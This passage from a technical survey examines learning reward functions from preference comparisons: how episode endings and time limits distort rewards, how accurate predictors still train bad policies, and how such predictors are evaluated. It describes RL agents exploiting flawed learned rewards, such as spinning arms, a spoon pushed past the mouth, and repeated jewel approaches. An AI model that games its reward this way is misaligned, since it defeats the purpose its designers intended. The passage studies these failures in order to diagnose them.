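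The penalty may be smaller in practice. The policy-gradient method that Christiano and colleagues used on Atari also trains a network to estimate future reward from the current screen, and the agent learns from the difference between that estimate and the reward it receives. Enduro's weather follows a timetable, so the network could learn to predict much of the weather's contribution, which would then cancel out of the difference. That would reduce the noise but not restore the driving reward to its original size relative to the entropy bonus.

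Dietterich and colleagues measured the learning delay in a simulated mobile phone network built from five days of data from 105 cells. An agent adjusted when phones switched frequency bands, and its reward fell as more users had low bandwidth, which depended heavily on how many people were using the network. After the researchers estimated and removed the part of the reward that the agent could not influence, learning converged in 165 steps. With the full reward, the agent had achieved 73% of the same improvement by then and needed another 90 steps to catch up. They also built a test in which the uncontrollable reward partly cancelled the controllable one, and, as their theory predicted, an agent trained on the true controllable part alone learned more slowly than one trained on the full reward.

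## Time limits and episode endings

The theorem of Dietterich and colleagues rules out harm from a faulty weather reward only if every episode lasts the same number of steps. Many standard environments don't meet this condition. A simulated robot's episode often ends when the robot falls over, and a game ends when the player runs out of lives. The agent's actions then affect how long it collects reward, which can distort what it learns even if the reward predictor ranks every pair of clips correctly.

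### Endings that reveal the task

Suppose a robot is meant to run forward but receives a reward of 0.69 at every step, whatever it does. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps, its total reward is always 690 and it has nothing to learn. If the episode instead ends when the robot falls, falling after 100 steps reduces the total to 69. The robot will then learn to stay upright even though no one has compared any clips. It learns this from the ending rule, which a programmer wrote with the task in mind.

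Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) ran almost exactly this experiment in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, a paper on adversarial imitation learning. In this method, a network called a discriminator learns to distinguish an expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent is rewarded for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The researchers used an untrained discriminator that gave the same output for everything, so the agent received a constant reward of 0.69 per step. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score. It beat an agent that had learned by copying the expert's actions, even though it had no demonstrations to learn from.

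Christiano and colleagues had already found that endings carry information about the task, so they removed all variable-length episodes to make human feedback the agent's only guidance. In the robotics tasks, where a fall used to end the episode, they let the episode continue and added a penalty to the true reward, which the agent had to learn from comparisons. Atari games still restarted when they were over, but the agent received no signal that it had lost a life or that the game had ended, so it experienced one continuous episode. When a program supplied the comparisons, they replaced the ending with a penalty in every game except Pong. The human contractors had written instructions to treat a clip that shows the agent dying as definitely bad and a clip that starts after the death as average play.

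The developers of imitation, a software library for learning rewards and policies from human data, warn that variable-length tasks can make test results misleading. In MountainCar, a car has to reach the top of a hill, which ends the episode. In CartPole, a cart has to balance a pole, and the episode ends when the pole falls. A reward learner can solve either task by getting only the sign of the reward right. Any constant negative reward makes the car hurry to the top to end the episode, and any constant positive reward makes the cart keep the pole up to prolong it. A high score on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that a predictor has learned what people care about.

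The way episodes end can also lead a policy to learn the wrong behaviour. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes robot policies that learn from an expert's emergency stops rather than from comparisons. In one experiment, each stop ended the episode but gave a reward of zero. The policy still learned to avoid stops, because stopping an episode cuts off all later reward. It also abandoned the behaviour of the original policy it was meant to stay close to, and its success rate collapsed.

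### The constant that comparisons cannot fix

A constant added to every step's predicted reward cancels out when two clips have equal length, so comparisons leave it undetermined. The constant still affects the policy if episodes vary in length. The agent receives zero reward after an episode ends, so the constant determines whether continuing is better or worse than ending the episode.

Take a task with a true reward of 0.05 per step, and compare an episode of 1,000 steps with one that ends after 100.

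| Constant added to each step | Reward per step | Total over 1,000 steps | Total over 100 steps | Better for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 50 | 5 | to survive |
| −0.1 | −0.05 | −50 | −5 | to end early |
| +0.1 | 0.15 | 150 | 15 | to survive |

All three reward functions fit the comparisons equally well. Discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, reduces the difference between the totals but does not eliminate it. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the totals in the second row become about −5.0 and −3.2, so ending early still gives the higher total.

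The positive constant gives the right answer in this table, but it can make an agent too cautious. Suppose a robot can stand still for 1,000 steps and earn no task reward, or run for 600 steps at 0.05 per step and then fall. Under the true reward, running earns 30 and standing still earns 0. With 0.1 added to each step, running earns 90 and standing still earns 100.

If every episode lasts 1,000 steps, adding a constant to the reward at each step raises every episode's total by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, prove that when episodes vary in length, the standard method can fail to recover the best policies, however many comparisons it has. In their simplest example, an agent loses one point for each step it takes to reach a goal. Adding two points per step turns this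 penalty into a one-point bonus, so the best policy becomes to avoid the goal forever.

In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built a pair of tests for this fault. The agent can move back and forth between two states for up to ten steps, or leave for a third state and end the episode early. Every state is worth +1 in one version and −1 in the other. The researchers trained agents with the 2017 method, using comparisons computed from the true reward. Within each version, all clips of equal length have the same total reward, so the comparisons contained no information about the sign, and the predictor kept whatever reward its random starting weights produced. Across 15 runs, some agents matched an expert and others did no better than chance.

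Knox and colleagues encountered the problem with human judges. In their grid-world task, a driver earns 50 points for reaching a destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and loses one for an ordinary move. In the first round of data collection, the two clips in a pair always had the same number of moves that did not end the episode. Predictors trained on these comparisons with the standard formula always led to policies worse than random driving.

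The researchers then added two kinds of pairs. Some paired a clip that ended the episode with one that did not. Others paired clips that ended at different times, with the shorter clip padded with zero-reward steps. With this padding, the predicted probability depends on the constant c added to the reward of each real step, so training can estimate c. For example, if one clip has three real steps and the other has one real step and two padded ones, the constant raises the first total by 3c and the second by c. The poor results of the first round may have had more than one cause, though, since those data also lacked direct comparisons between clips that ended the episode and clips that did not.

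Another solution is to change what the formula assumes about people. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its *regret*, which is how much the clip's actions fall short of the best possible ones. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end)),

where V is the most reward an agent can still earn from a given position. Suppose the driver is three moves from a goal and each move costs one point. A move towards the goal has a regret of −3 − (−1 − 2) = 0, and a move away has a regret of −3 − (−1 − 4) = 2. The sums of rewards are both −1, so the standard formula predicts a coin toss, while the regret formula predicts that people will prefer the move towards the goal. That preference also rules out a bonus of +1 per move, because with such a bonus heading for the goal would be the mistake.

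The regret formula predicted the human choices better. Its average loss on 1,812 comparisons was 0.573, compared with 0.620 for the standard formula and 0.693 for guessing. But it requires V for every reward function considered during training, which takes a lot of computation. Knox and colleagues approximated V in a small grid with a linear reward, a much simpler setting than Atari images.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) uses the same delivery task, in which a policy trained on a badly learned reward could never end the episode and score minus infinity. The paper applies a discount factor of 0.999, so an endless penalty of one point per step totals −1,000. This keeps the score finite, but the predictor can still get the sign wrong. If it predicted +1 per step, wandering forever would be worth 1,000 points, far more than the 50 for a delivery.

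### Survival bias in imitation learning

In adversarial imitation learning, the reward formula can fix the sign of the reward. Suppose D is the discriminator's estimated probability that a step came from the expert. One common reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so the agent gains by prolonging the episode. Another, log D, is never positive, so the agent gains by ending the episode.

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the bias towards survival with an expert that reaches a goal in two moves. The agent can make the first move, go back, repeat the first move and then go to the goal. Once the discriminator is fully trained to tell these two paths apart, the first move earns 0.69, the move to the goal earns 1.10 and the move back earns nothing. At a discount of 0.99, the expert's path is worth 1.78 and the detour is worth 2.44, so the agent has a reason to move back and forth. The effect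 was severe on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block quickly, where the agent failed completely with the positive reward and 600 human demonstrations.

Kostrikov and colleagues stopped assuming that an ended episode is worth zero. They added an artificial state that the agent enters after every ending and let the discriminator learn a reward for it, much as the padded steps of Knox and colleagues let comparisons include what follows an ending. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that this does not handle tasks with several kinds of ending, only some of which are successes, because the artificial state they describe looks the same after a success and after a failure. The developers of the imitation library object instead that the correction removes the bias but the ending still reveals information about the task.

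### Making every episode the same length

Fixed-length episodes remove both the leak and the effect of the constant. By default, the imitation library stops with an error when a user tries to train a reward predictor from comparisons on a variable-length task. Users can switch off this check, and the developers name a few cases where that makes sense. One is a task with a trivial ending condition but a complex goal, such as a robot solving a Rubik's cube in episodes that end if it falls over. The developers ask users in these cases to disclose prominently the extra information that episode endings provide.

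The imitation library's tutorial *Learning a Reward Function using Preference Comparisons on Atari* shows how to make every run of Asteroids the same length. One piece of code, called a wrapper, restarts the game whenever it ends, and a second stops the run after exactly 100 steps, so a run can contain several games. The 100-step limit is only for demonstration, and a comment in the code recommends a much longer one for real training.

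Removing early endings slows learning because the agent spends time in stretches where its actions no longer matter. A robot that falls 100 steps into a 1,000-step episode may spend the other 900 on the floor, and some of the clips that people compare will show it lying there.

Automatic restarts also leave the agent some control over what it experiences. Suppose the predictor gives 0.1 points per step for the first 100 steps of a game and 0.05 per step after that. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that keeps playing gets 55 points, while an agent that loses on purpose every 100 steps gets 100. To remove this incentive, the predictor would have to subtract more than 5 points for each of the nine restarts. The contractors' rule about clips that show a death therefore matters so much on Atari because the ending itself no longer reduces the agent's reward.

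A large constant added to every reward can still hinder learning even when it leaves the best policy unchanged. Reward centering addresses this by subtracting a running estimate of the average reward. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested it on tasks that never end and found that algorithms with centering were insensitive to an added constant. Christiano and colleagues removed any such constant when they normalised their predicted rewards. This would have been risky with variable-length episodes, because an agent playing worse than average would earn negative rewards and gain by ending the game.

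### A time limit the agent cannot see

When every episode ends at the same time limit, an agent that sees only the current screen cannot tell whether it has 900 steps left or one, so identical observations can have very different futures. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows that this can lead to poor policies and unstable training even when the reward is correct.

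Their simplest example has two states. In the first, the agent can stay and earn nothing, or jump to the second and earn 1. It can't leave the second state, where it loses 1 point per step until time runs out. With ten steps in total, the agent scores 1 − 9 = −8 if it jumps at once and 1 if it jumps on the last step. An agent that knows the time can learn to wait for nine steps and then jump, but one that doesn't can do no better than stay in the first state.

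The hidden limit also distorts the agent's estimates of future reward. Many algorithms update the estimate for one state using the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, which is called *bootstrapping*. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, so an endless future is worth 100. In the middle of an episode, the update pulls the estimate towards 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If the time limit falls when the agent sees the same observation, and the algorithm treats it as a real ending, the update pulls the estimate towards 1. The agent learns an average of the two, which is wrong in both cases.

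Pardo and colleagues propose two treatments, depending on whether the task really ends at the time limit. If it does, they add the remaining time to the agent's input. This improved performance and stability on a range of simulated robotics tasks. With this input, the Hopper agent learned to dive forward just before the end to gain a little extra distance. An agent without this input, trained with no discounting, sometimes stood still and collected the bonus for staying upright.

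A robot that is meant to keep moving should not dive at the end of an episode. If the time limit exists only for convenience in training, the episode still stops there, but the learning algorithm continues to bootstrap, so the agent's estimate includes the reward it could have earned afterwards. A Hopper trained this way on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

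A small grid world shows how the two treatments lead to different behaviour. One goal gives a reward of 50 and the other 20, each move gives a reward of −1, and episodes last at most three steps. The agent with the clock goes to the nearer goal if it can get there in time and otherwise stays where it is. The agent that bootstraps past the limit heads for the more rewarding goal, as it should if the limit is artificial. The standard agent always heads for the nearer goal, even when it can't reach it in time.

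The time limit in Rahtz's shortened Enduro was artificial, so bootstrapping would suit it better than a clock. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* recommends the same treatment for emergency stops, where the episode ends but the update still includes the estimated value of the state in which the expert stopped the robot. Bootstrapping needs reliable value estimates for the states at the cut-off, and in preference learning those estimates depend on the predicted reward. If the predictor overrates such a state, the policy will learn from an inflated estimate of future reward that it never gets to test.

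### When the predictor sees a clock

The policy and the reward predictor often receive the same observations, so a clock that helps the policy can harm the predictor. Clips from late in an episode often show better behaviour, because a runner needs time to get up to speed, so people tend to choose the later clip. A predictor that sees the elapsed time can then learn to give higher rewards to later timesteps, whatever the behaviour. This is the same mechanism as with brightness in Enduro. The invented numbers below illustrate the effect.

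Suppose that the predictor adds 0.0001 to the reward for each step that has already passed. If two 25-step clips start 400 steps apart but are otherwise equal, the later one scores 25 × 400 × 0.0001 = 1 point higher, which gives it a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Over a whole episode, this bonus grows roughly with the square of the episode's length, from about 0.5 points in 100 steps to 50 in 1,000. When episodes vary in length, the agent therefore has a strong reason to survive, whether or not survival is part of the task.

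When all episodes have the same length, the clock term adds the same 50 points to each one and, like the additive weather term, doesn't change the best policy. A predictor that multiplied speed by elapsed time would give almost no reward for running early in an episode, so the agent might barely move until later.

If the true reward does not depend on time, a natural precaution is to give the remaining time to the policy and to the network that estimates its future reward, but not to the reward predictor. But if a person wants a robot to reach a door before it closes, the predictor needs the time as an input because the reward depends on whether the robot is late.

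Leaving out the number may not be enough either. Pardo and colleagues note that other parts of an observation, such as the distance a robot has travelled, can correlate with time. Enduro's scenery does too, so a predictor without a timer could still learn to favour a particular time of day.

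## Accurate predictors that train bad policies

The obvious way to check a reward predictor is to hold back some comparisons during training and count how often it assigns the preferred clip a higher total reward. A predictor can pass this check almost perfectly, yet a policy trained on its rewards can still fail at the task. This failure is called reward misidentification. Tien and colleagues studied it systematically in simulated tasks, where they could use a known reward both to label the comparisons and to score the resulting policies.

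Besides Reacher, where an arm has to touch a target, their main tasks were Feeding, in which a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and Itch Scratching, in which the robot scratches a spot on a person's arm. The predictor received numbers, such as positions and joint angles, instead of images. To produce behaviour of varying quality, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward and replaced 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of its actions with random ones. Their largest dataset contained 324 runs produced this way. Pairing every run with every other gives 52,326 comparisons. In each comparison, a program labelled the run with the higher true reward as better.

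They then fitted a small network to the comparisons, froze it, and trained a new policy on its output for a million steps. They also trained a second policy on the true reward to measure what was achievable. The results are averages over three runs.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success rate of the policy trained on the predictor | Success rate of the policy trained on the true reward |
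|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

A low success rate could also mean that the reinforcement learning algorithm had failed to maximise a good reward. To check this, Tien and colleagues scored both policies with the predictor. In Reacher, the total predicted reward was 45.0 for the failing policy and 3.4 for the successful one. The totals were 277 and 124 in Feeding, and 16.6 and 10.3 in Itch Scratching. The algorithm had maximised the predicted reward, so the predictor was at fault.

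More data helped less than one might expect. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 5.7% to 60.3% in Feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in Reacher and from zero to 1.3% in Itch Scratching. In a fourth task, Lunar Lander, the predictor reached 94.3% accuracy with the largest dataset, but the policy trained on its rewards scored −747, compared with 179 for the policy trained on the true reward.

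Much of the high accuracy comes from how the researchers built the test. It consisted of 1,770 pairs drawn from 60 new runs of the same noisy experts. If the six noise levels were equally common, 85% of these pairs compared a run with more random actions to one with fewer. A predictor can get most of them right by distinguishing purposeful movement from jitter. But a policy trained on that predictor can move in ways that the noisy experts never did.

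### What the predictors had learned

To find the faults, the researchers used *gradient saliency maps*. At each step of a run, they calculated how much a slight increase in each input alone would change the predicted reward. They also recorded how widely each input varied during the run.

In Reacher, the map showed the small weight on joint speed that led the policy to fold the arm and spin it. The recorded speeds covered an enormous range. The map also showed errors on relevant features. The predictor rewarded distance from the target along one axis, and it rewarded one of the two motor torques, although the true reward penalises both. It still correctly gave a lower score to a run in which the arm only folded than to one in which the arm touched the target. A run in which the folded arm also spun scored far above both.

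The error in Feeding concerned a relevant feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. Let d be this position in centimetres, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. If we ignore the other parts of the reward, the true reward behaves like −|d| and the learned one like d.

| Position of the spoon | d | True reward, −\|d\| | Learned reward, d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm in front of the mouth | −10 | −10 | −10 |
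| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm behind the mouth | 10 | −10 | 10 |

The two formulas agree everywhere in front of the face, and in most training runs the spoon approached from there. The policy therefore moved the spoon towards the mouth, past it and behind the person's head. The saliency map showed a nearly constant slope, whereas a correct predictor's slope would have changed sign at the mouth.

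Itch Scratching had the same kind of position error. Its predictor also gave weight to the movements of two arm joints, so the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles while keeping the tip near the itch.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, had already combined saliency maps with hand-made inputs to test interpretations of the maps. They fitted their predictors to the true reward in runs of an expert policy rather than to human comparisons, so their results show that a predictor can learn the wrong rule even when every training label is the exact reward.

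In one experiment, an agent moved around an 11-by-11 grid and earned 1 point for covering a goal square, which was in one of two corners. The predictor received images from before and after each move. Finding the goal requires the first image, because the agent hides the goal by standing on it, but the saliency map showed that the prediction depended almost entirely on the second. The researchers guessed that the predictor predicted 1 point whenever the second image showed no goal, and they drew images to check. The prediction was close to 1 when they erased the goal from the grid, and close to 0 when they drew two goals with the agent standing on one of them.

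An agent trained with this rule still learned a good policy in a new grid with two goals. Standing on either goal earned a reward of about 0 and standing anywhere else earned slightly less, so reaching a goal was the best option. Michaud and colleagues point out that the same predictor would fail completely in a grid containing an object that erased the goals, because the agent would head for that object.

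They also tested Atari predictors by blurring one region of the screen at a time and measuring the change in predicted reward. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the score display mattered most. Christiano and colleagues had blacked out the score to keep predictors from relying on it. In Breakout, the ball mattered most, because the displayed score changes one step too late to help with the prediction.

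The Seaquest result shows how little can be inferred about a policy from a saliency map. When the researchers removed the score display, the predictor's output became much noisier. A policy trained on this noisy output scored 540, or 58% of what a policy trained on the true reward achieved without the display. With the display present, the predictor-trained policy scored 712, or 41% of what the true-reward policy achieved. The predictor clearly relied on the display, but removing it did not widen the gap between predictor-trained and true-reward policies.

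A saliency map gives equal importance to every change in the reward predictor's output, but only some changes affect which behaviour earns the most reward. For example, doubling every reward changes the output a lot without changing the best policy. Swapping the rewards of the two best states can completely change what the agent does, even though the output may hardly change. The 2024 paper *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* builds on this line of work by replacing hand-made inputs with whole alternative trajectories.

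### Removing inputs, adding mistakes and enlarging the network

Tien and colleagues tested whether irrelevant inputs cause the problem by removing them in Reacher, where 8 of the predictor's 13 inputs are irrelevant to the true reward. With 7,140 comparisons, the policy's performance fell almost linearly with the number of irrelevant inputs left in, and removing all eight improved it drastically. The predictor's accuracy on held-out comparisons improved only slightly, so it was a poor guide to how much the policy improved.

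In Feeding, about half of the inputs are irrelevant, but removing them did not help. This fits the saliency map, since the inputs still included the spoon's position relative to the mouth and the training runs still came from the front. The result limits what one can conclude from Reacher. Irrelevant features can make a predictor go wrong outside its training data, but relevant features can also produce this pattern of high accuracy and bad behaviour. Hiding relevant inputs causes further damage.

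In the Itch Scratching task, more data, a larger network and the removal of irrelevant inputs all failed to produce a policy that could scratch. The true reward requires the tool to touch the target, to have moved a minimum distance since the last contact, and to press no harder than a set limit. The predictor's existing inputs contained all the numbers needed to work this out. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had just scratched. They suspect that the network settles on simple correlations that hold throughout a run before it learns a rule that combines several inputs.

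For label noise, they simulated four imperfect judges:

- one whose choices become more random as the two runs get closer in reward
- one who gives less weight to the early part of a run
- one who skips pairs in which both runs are poor
- one who picks the wrong run 10% of the time.

Policy performance fell sharply while test accuracy stayed high. With the first and third judges, the predictors were at least as accurate as with a perfect judge, but the policies were far worse. Some predictors with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than predictors with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data.

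Mislabelled comparisons did less harm in Atari experiments. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, estimated that their human judges mislabelled between 5 and 10% of pairs. When they added errors at those rates to computed labels, performance fell little in most of their nine games, but it fell badly in Montezuma's Revenge. Their loss function already assumed that 10% of answers were random, and they kept collecting new comparisons as the policy changed. Either difference could explain the better results, but the experiments did not test them separately. *Residual Reward Models*, a robotics paper from 2025, also treats mistaken labels as a weakness of the standard method. Its method adds a learned correction to a reward specified in advance. Mistaken labels generally affected it less, though severe errors still did harm.

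Using a larger network did not reliably help either. In Feeding with the full 52,326 comparisons, performance rose steadily with network size. In Reacher, it rose at first and then fell below that of the smallest network. With only 780 comparisons, larger networks tended to do worse, which is consistent with overfitting.

### A good ranking with a poor policy

Results on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, differed from those on the other tasks. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the predictor receives as a single input. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 86.0% of the time on this task.

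| Comparisons | Predicted reward of the policy trained on the predictor | Predicted reward of the policy trained on the true reward | Success rate of the policy trained on the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 1,608 | 1,101 | 39.7% |
| 7,140 | 684 | 676 | 64.7% |
| 52,326 | 191 | 816 | 33.0% |

With few comparisons, the predictor favoured the worse policy, as in Reacher, but with the most comparisons it strongly favoured the better one. The policy trained on that predictor was still poor, which Tien and colleagues attribute to reinforcement learning. They expect longer training with better settings to fix this, but they did not report such a run.

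Their explanation is plausible, since a policy with a much higher predicted reward existed and training did not find it. But the algorithm did find a good policy when it had the true reward, so the learned reward may have been harder to optimize. A predictor that correctly scores a fully trained policy that runs fast above one that runs slowly can still fail to train a good policy if its rewards early in training don't clearly show how to improve.

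### Measuring the distance between two rewards

When a benchmark has a known reward, researchers can compare the predictor with that reward directly. Raw differences would be misleading, because two rewards can have very different values but lead to the same best policy. The EPIC distance, introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), ignores three harmless differences: multiplication by a positive constant, an added constant, and *potential shaping*.

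Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Suppose Φ is 5 in one room and 0 elsewhere, with no discounting. The agent gains 5 points when it enters the room and loses them when it leaves, so it gains nothing by going back and forth. The best policy stays the same if the final state is handled suitably.

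EPIC first converts both rewards to a standard form without potential shaping. It then calculates the correlation ρ between them over a chosen set of moves and turns it into a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

Perfect agreement gives 0, no correlation gives 0.707 and perfect disagreement gives 1. The result depends on which moves go into the calculation, so Tien and colleagues calculated it twice, once on the kind of behaviour the predictor had trained on and once on the behaviour of the policy that later maximised its output. The correlations in this table follow from the formula.

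| Hidden layers of the predictor | Distance on training behaviour | Correlation | Distance on the policy's behaviour | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 and 64 units | 0.233 | 0.89 | 0.598 | 0.28 |
| 256, 256 and 256 units | 0.210 | 0.91 | 0.707 | 0.00 |

The larger network's predictions were slightly closer to the true reward on the training behaviour but much further from it on the policy's behaviour. In the states the policy reached, the larger network's predictions had no overall correlation with the true reward.

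Label noise in Feeding was also associated with a reversal. The predictor trained on noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one trained on perfect labels when measured on the training behaviour, with an EPIC distance of 0.136 compared with 0.165. It was further away on the policies' behaviour, at 0.164 compared with 0.130, which correspond to correlations of about 0.95 and 0.97. The policies differed greatly in performance, so a small gap in EPIC distance can accompany a large gap in behaviour.

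EPIC requires the true reward, which limits its use as a warning system, as Michaud and colleagues point out. People use reward learning because they can't write that reward down. The most informative distance also requires data on the policy's own behaviour, so it can't be computed in time to prevent the training of a bad policy.

EPIC produces the standard form by averaging rewards over combinations of states that may never follow one another in the environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that this tests a learned reward outside its training data, where its values are inaccurate.

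A second objection is that a small EPIC distance may guarantee too little. The 2020 paper proves that the distance limits how much reward one can lose by optimising the wrong function. *STARC* (2023) proves that no metric of EPIC's type gives a sound guarantee once the loss is measured against the range of scores that policies can achieve. In Enduro, for example, suppose one reward is daylight plus driving quality and another is daylight minus driving quality, where the two parts are independent and daylight has four times the standard deviation. If both parts depend only on the current state, the correlation between the rewards is (16 − 1) / (16 + 1), or 0.88, and the EPIC distance is 0.24. But the agent can't influence the daylight, so the best possible driving maximises the first reward and the worst maximises the second.

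Researchers still build on the method. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), for example, uses the same three invariances. In the original experiments, the distance also predicted how well policies would perform, even in unfamiliar environments. The reversals that Tien and colleagues observed suggest that such predictions depend heavily on the choice of transitions.

### Measuring how far the policy has moved

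Researchers can measure distribution shift without knowing the true reward. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether a step came from the predictor's training data or from the trained policy, using 50 runs from each. They used its outputs to estimate the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The divergence can change depending on which distribution comes first, so they added the values for both orders.

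In Feeding, the shift was 4.7 with perfect labels and 13.2 with noisy ones, which also led to worse behaviour. In Itch Scratching, adding the input that indicates scratching reduced the shift from 15.6 to 8.6. But the shift did not always track performance. Removing the irrelevant inputs in Feeding increased it from 4.7 to 7.0, and in Reacher with the largest dataset, noisy labels produced slightly less shift than perfect ones. A large shift shows that the predictor is being applied to data unlike its training data, where its predictions may or may not be wrong.

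The researchers also tried to fix the problem with this measure by subtracting a penalty from the reward when the policy strayed from the training data. They tested four penalty strengths, from 0.01 to 10, and none helped. Performance got even worse, apparently because the agent learned to exploit the classifier as well as the predictor. They had trained the classifier in advance and did not update it as the policy changed, so this failure is weak evidence about penalties that adapt during training.

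### Training a new policy on a frozen predictor

In the 2017 training loop, the predictor and the policy are trained together. Good behaviour at the end shows that the whole sequence of predictors trained this policy well, but the final predictor may still describe the task poorly. Researchers can test the final predictor by freezing it and training a new policy from random weights. The main experiments of Tien and colleagues were tests of this kind, since their predictors stayed fixed during policy training.

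Ibarz and colleagues ran the test on nine Atari games. Their original agents learned from expert demonstrations and 6,800 comparisons that a program labelled from the game score. For each game, they froze the predictor from the most successful run and trained a new agent on it for 50 million steps. The new agents did not do significantly better than the originals in any game, even though they had a finished predictor from the start. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, and their predicted reward kept rising while their game score collapsed.

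These failures can occur without irrelevant features. Ibarz and colleagues found that predicted and true rewards agreed less well over 25 steps than over 1,000, and they linked the loopholes to badly timed rewards. Suppose a predictor gives a reward just before the agent picks up a jewel instead of when it does. Most clips that show the approach also show the pickup, so the comparisons barely reveal the error. The agent can then collect the reward repeatedly by approaching the jewel and backing away.

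During joint training, the exploit soon appears in the clips, and the judge marks it as bad. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation only with frozen predictors and concluded that continued feedback prevents it in Atari games. In a smaller test, Tien and colleagues added comparisons of the current policy's behaviour over 50 rounds and updated both the predictor and the policy each time. The policy still performed poorly, although the predictor's test error stayed very low.

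In the Atari study, Enduro shows the opposite mismatch. Its predictor appeared to be the worst trained of the nine, with a loss more than four times the theoretical minimum. A fast car gains points almost continuously, so two similar clips often differ by a single point, and the program still labels one as better. The predictor could not tell such clips apart, but it did learn to recognise important events such as crashes. Its reward totals followed the game score closely, and the agents averaged between about 1,200 and 1,600 points, compared with 641 for the human expert. Scores that high probably take several game days, during which the scenery changes. A predictor can therefore get many close comparisons wrong and still train a good policy, at least in a game about overtaking.

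McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, investigated what makes retraining fail. In HalfCheetah, they collected 2,000 computed comparisons during joint training and varied only how long the original policy practised between rounds, from a total of 1 million steps to 8 million. They repeated each setting ten times and trained five new policies on each frozen predictor. Longer practice made the original policies better and the new ones worse.

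They explain that a policy trained for longer soon runs well most of the time, so most of the clips show good running too. With 1 million steps, the clips ranged from poor to excellent running. With 8 million, most showed running near the top of that range. A new policy starts out running poorly, and the predictor gives poor guidance at that stage because it was trained on few examples of poor running. The original policy had passed through that stage under earlier versions of the predictor, so its performance could not reveal the gap.

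A second experiment used a 20-by-20 grid divided into two rooms and rewarded staying in the inner one. The original policies stayed inside, so the data contained little about the outer room. Single predictors gave some outer squares very high rewards by accident. Some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, and some earned close to nothing.

Averaging five predictors removed these failures in all 20 runs, although it hardly changed the original policies. Accidental errors differ between networks, so averaging shrinks them. If one predictor gives an unvisited square 20 points and the other four give it 1, the average is 4.8, which is less than the 10 points available in the inner room. Averaging should help less when all five predictors learn the same error, as they might if every good clip were also bright.

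In a smaller grid, the researchers found that longer practice increased the predictor's EPIC distance from the true reward without harming new policies. If they had relied on EPIC alone, they would have rejected predictors that worked. McKinney and colleagues recommend that more studies include retraining. Retraining tests what matters most, whether a predictor can train a good new policy, but each test covers only one learning algorithm and one environment, and someone still has to judge the new policy's behaviour.

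### Swapping the colours

In 2026, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* tested a fault deliberately built into the training data. A simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, one red and one blue. In each task's training data the larger cube always had the same colour, so size and colour predicted the labels equally well. The researchers then swapped the colours. The table shows the accuracy of standard predictors trained on one task at a time, using either a list of each cube's properties or camera images.

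| Task | Properties, usual colours | Properties, swapped | Images, usual colours | Images, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 98.0% | 54.0% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Push | 100% | 98.7% | 100% | 61.0% |
| Place | 100% | 83.0% | 98.0% | 46.0% |
| Pull | 100% | 86.7% | 100% | 5.3% |

Guessing would give 50%, so an accuracy of 5.3% means the predictor chose the wrong cube almost every time, as it would if it had learned colour and ignored size. When the predictor received the list of properties, the damage ranged from severe in the picking task to negligible in the pushing task, even though colour was an equally good cue in both. The damage was worse in all four tasks when it received images. Backgrounds had the same effect. When the researchers swapped the floor colours that had accompanied good and bad pushing, accuracy fell to 23.3% in one task and 11.3% in another.

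This test is harsher than the one in Reacher because the training data did not separate the effects of size and colour. It shows that a predictor can be highly accurate on familiar comparisons while relying entirely on an irrelevant feature. However, a program, rather than people, again supplied all the labels.

Accuracy was more informative when measured on comparisons outside the training distribution. In a separate set of robot tasks, the paper reports a correlation of 0.92 between this accuracy and the success of the resulting policies. That figure comes from only four training methods, so it is a rough guide at best. This measure also depends on having the right comparisons. For Reacher, they would have had to include a rapidly spinning arm, which Tien and colleagues saw only after they had trained a policy.

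## Changing the training environment

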